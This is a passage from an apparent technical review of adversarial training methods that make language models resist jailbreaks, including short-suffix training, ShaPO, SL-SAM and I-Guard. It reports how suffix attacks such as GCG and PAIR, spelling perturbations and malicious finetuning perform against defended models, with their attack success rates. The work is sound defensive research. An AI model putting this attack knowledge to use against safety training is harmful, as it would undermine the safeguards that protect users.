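$\varepsilon$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Nobody knows its value for real text, and at 1 the bound guarantees nothing. DAT also trains on the best 16 prompts out of 1,000, not on a fair sample, so the theorem doesn't describe the actual training. The filtering had a large effect. With models matched for compliance on harmless requests, training on the best 16 prompts gave 78% resistance to Inpainting, and training on the worst 16 gave 39%.

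Helpfulness falls considerably. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the XSTest score from 74.8% to 46.4%, while CAT lowered it to 54.4%. The results cover one checkpoint per model, which is enough to show overfitting to a type of attack but not whether robustness declines late in training.

### Training on short suffixes

Robustness transfers better within a single family of attacks. A suffix attack appends tokens to a harmful request, and longer suffixes tend to work better but take more time to produce during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on suffixes with length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

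Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps, which learns a linear rule from $N$ examples in its prompt. The attacker adds altered examples at the end. The upper limit on the model's error contains the term

$$N^2 \cdot \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} = N^2 \left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4.$$

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, this term becomes 16 times as large. Doubling the training length brings it back down. The true error could behave differently, since this is only a limit on it.

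The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting. For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 in all five models. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

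The rule was less reliable for suffix attacks that the models had not trained on. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one such attack and zero for another. Training reduced most success rates for two other attacks to near zero, leaving little variation to correlate.

Training with longer suffixes also did little to improve resistance to PAIR, an attack that rewords the request instead of adding a suffix. PAIR succeeded on 84% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. The increase from 42% to 55% could be due to chance, since there were only 100 test requests. Suffix length is somewhat like the perturbation limit for images, in that training at one strength can help a model resist a stronger version of the same attack without helping it resist a different attack.

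### How ShaPO applies SAM to a few neurons

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, February 2026) proposes ShaPO, the closest counterpart to SAFER for language models. ShaPO applies SAM to the small part of a model that seems to matter most for safe behaviour. However, it does no adversarial training and addresses two other problems, mistakes in the training labels and requests that differ from those in training (domain shift).

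ShaPO builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$. One answer, $y^w$, is the safer, and the other is $y^l$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big), \qquad r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to an answer. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the safer answer.

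ShaPO then works as follows.

1. Train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell safe answers from unsafe ones using the vectors in the model's last layer. This gives a direction $p$ that separates the two.
2. Score every neuron in the MLP layers. When a neuron is active, it adds a fixed "value vector" $v_j$ to the block's output, and its score is $|v_j \cdot p|$.
3. Select the top 1% of neurons.
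4. Train with SAM, but move only the selected neurons' weights in the uphill step. The update itself still changes every weight.

ShaPO uses the SAM gradient on every fifth update and the ordinary gradient on the rest. SAFER selects what to train by gradient size and freezes everything else.

Yang and colleagues checked that their score finds sensitive weights, whereas Gopal and colleagues did not run the equivalent check for layers. Moving the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, produced over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss. Moving the same number of randomly chosen neurons produced much less.

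The exact score is unclear, because the paper defines it as the product above but later describes it as cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Suppose $p = (0.6, 0.8)$ and two neurons have value vectors (3, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron ranks higher by product (1.8 versus 1), but the second ranks higher by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.6).

### ShaPO's results

Yang and colleagues trained four models on one safety dataset and tested them on four other safety datasets. ShaPO-T uses the preference pairs directly, while ShaPO-R adds a separate reward model that scores each answer's safety. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers. The strongest of the seven baselines was Dr.DPO, a version of DPO that allows for unreliable labels. The other baselines included the untrained models, ordinary fine-tuning and three other DPO variants.

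| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | ShaPO-T | ShaPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.21% | 23.90% | 7.71% | 6.91% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.58% | 1.20% | 0.59% | 0.99% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 22.85% | 2.09% | 1.37% | 0.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.39% | 1.05% | 0.42% | 0.55% |

Yang and colleagues call this the attack success rate, but the requests come from fixed collections, and nobody optimised an attack against the finished models. They also measured only safety, so their results don't show whether the models refuse harmless requests more often.

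Most of the large improvement over DPO comes from Dr.DPO and the reward model rather than SAM. The main ShaPO figures appear to come from versions built on Dr.DPO, because the versions built on plain DPO did much worse. On LLaMA-3-8B, one of the two judge models classified 28.78% of answers as harmful with DPO, 17.33% after adding the reward model, and 15.98% after also adding ShaPO-R, so the reward model provided most of that gain. Adding ShaPO-R to Dr.DPO and the reward model reduced the rate from 2.25% to 1.30%.

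A test with plain DPO on LLaMA-3-8B isolates the value of being selective. MD and NV are the two judges.

| Weights that SAM moves | Same dataset, MD | Same dataset, NV | New datasets, MD | New datasets, NV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.57% | 14.41% | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| Random neurons | 26.89% | 14.34% | 28.56% | 16.87% |
| All | 25.56% | 13.03% | 26.83% | 15.12% |
| Selected neurons | 27.32% | 13.91% | 26.31% | 14.12% |

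On new datasets, applying SAM to only the selected neurons beat applying it to the whole model by 0.52 points according to one judge and 1.00 according to the other. On the training dataset, it did worse by 1.76 and 0.88 points. Whole-model SAM achieved about four fifths of the selective version's improvement on new datasets by the first judge's scores and two thirds by the second's. Yang and colleagues suggest that controlling every weight also restricts those that help the model adapt to unfamiliar requests. They may be right, but the differences are small and the table doesn't show the spread over repeated runs.

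The choice of neurons seems to matter when SAM perturbs only a few, since perturbing random ones made almost no difference. SAFER's comparison with random layers gave a similar result under AutoAttack.

ShaPO also performed better than the baselines when Yang and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the training labels. ShaPO-R did best, but its reward model had been trained on data from the same family, presumably with the original labels, so it could supply some of the information that the reversals had removed. ShaPO-T still outperformed the baselines without this help.

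On LLaMA-3-8B, the largest curvature was 15.0 with DPO, 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO-T, and safety improved in the same order. Dr.DPO lowered the curvature without any sharpness control, so a flatter loss may be partly a result of better training rather than its cause. Training took 89 minutes with ShaPO-T and 46 with DPO.

### SL-SAM makes SAM cheaper

SL-SAM, also from February 2026, treats layers more like SAFER does. Cheng and colleagues give each layer a probability of selection and draw a new set of layers for every update. In a model with 200 layers and a target of 20%, each layer starts with a probability of 0.2, so about 40 are selected. Both steps of SAM use only the selected layers. Layers with large gradients then become more likely to be selected again, while a minimum probability ensures that every layer can still be chosen.

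The method saves time and memory with little loss of accuracy. The table gives each model's average score over eight language tasks and the savings relative to using SAM on all layers. The RoBERTa savings are for the larger of the two tasks that Cheng and colleagues timed.

| Model | No SAM | SAM, all layers | SL-SAM | Time saved | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 86.04 | 86.92 | 86.78 | 25.8% | 20.0% |
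| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.04 | 59.29 | 59.36 | 20.5% | 7.6% |

SL-SAM had the highest average on Llama-3.2-3B, but the averages of all five methods compared were within 0.33 points of one another. Gradient size appears to be a useful guide for choosing layers. When Cheng and colleagues chose them uniformly at random instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image task, fell by 1.64 points.

All of these measure ordinary performance. The paper's "robustness study" varies the share of active layers and involves no attacks. The results therefore support layer selection as a way to save computation, but they don't show that it helps resist attacks. The time savings would also shrink in adversarial training, because generating the attacks takes most of the time.

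### I-Guard trains a small share of the weights

*I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tests selective training against attacks, but without SAM. The attacks change spellings by writing words as they sound or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. The tasks are checking claims about climate change and judging the sentiment of posts that mix Hindi and English.

I-Guard scores a weight $w$ by $|\partial L/\partial w| \cdot |w|$, averaged over many rounds in which it temporarily zeroes a random subset of weights. It computes this score on both attacked texts that the model gets wrong and the original versions, which the model gets right. It then trains the whole matrices that contain the weights whose scores rise the most. Unlike SAFER's score, this one doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled, because it multiplies each gradient by its weight.

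The table gives accuracy for two versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model than Llama.

| Task and spelling change | Original, attacked | Full training, clean | Full training, attacked | I-Guard, clean | I-Guard, attacked | Share trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, phonetic | 51.21% | 71.44% | 75.17% | 69.27% | 69.79% | 21.8% |
| Claims, symbols | 49.91% | 71.61% | 76.90% | 72.13% | 74.82% | 26.1% |
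| Sentiment, phonetic | 40.46% | 67.13% | 60.43% | 67.96% | 56.31% | 29.0% |
| Sentiment, symbols | 40.25% | 65.72% | 72.16% | 67.78% | 67.13% | 27.7% |

On attacked text, I-Guard recovered most of the lost accuracy but scored 2 to 5 points below full adversarial training. On clean text, it scored slightly higher than full adversarial training in three of the four comparisons. Training very few weights gave much of the benefit. For phonetic changes to claims, training only 0.016% of the model gave 68.48% accuracy on attacked text, compared with 69.79% from training 21.8%.

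With Llama-3.2-1B, I-Guard trained 20 to 25 of the 224 LoRA modules and was 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on attacked text than adversarial training of all 224. But its accuracy on attacked text was only 39% to 40%, and random guessing would get about 33% because each task has three classes.

Mamta and Cocarascu also compared I-Guard with training a random 30% of BERT's weights, using symbol changes on the sentiment task. Accuracy on attacked text was 67.13% with I-Guard and 62.98% with randomly chosen weights, while clean accuracy was almost the same. I-Guard also helped against spelling changes not used in training. When characters were deleted, accuracy on claims was 49.82% for the original model and 68.05% with I-Guard. There are no figures for full adversarial training on these unseen changes, so we can't tell whether selecting weights made the robustness more general.

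I-Guard's attack is weaker than PGD-AT's because it generates adversarial texts once, against the original model, and doesn't update them during training. In three of the four rows, the fully trained models were more accurate on attacked text than on clean text, which is odd if misspellings only make the task harder. The attack keeps changing words until the original model fails, so the trained models may be able to infer something about the correct answer from the number of misspellings.

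### The missing experiment

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to layer selection in adversarial training of a chatbot. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of 12 open models, one layer at a time, and found that safety failures clustered around certain layers. They report that training with disturbances at those layers made the models safer under such disturbances without harming their general abilities. They did not use SAM.

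*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studied a different threat, in which an attacker downloads a model and retrains it on harmful examples. It tested two defences inspired by SAM on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one test, the retrained model gave harmful answers to 57.4% and 72.6% of requests with these defences, compared with 56.0% after plain safety training. A method that trained against much larger weight changes reduced the rate to 18.2%. Stability under small weight changes evidently doesn't guarantee stability under large ones.

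SAFER's approach should be fairly easy to test directly. CAT works with gradients, so scoring the layers would add little computation. Researchers could compare CAT alone, CAT with SAM on every layer, CAT with SAM on selected layers while the others keep training, and CAT with the other layers frozen. They should test with an attack that was not used in training, and compare models that are equally willing to answer harmless requests.
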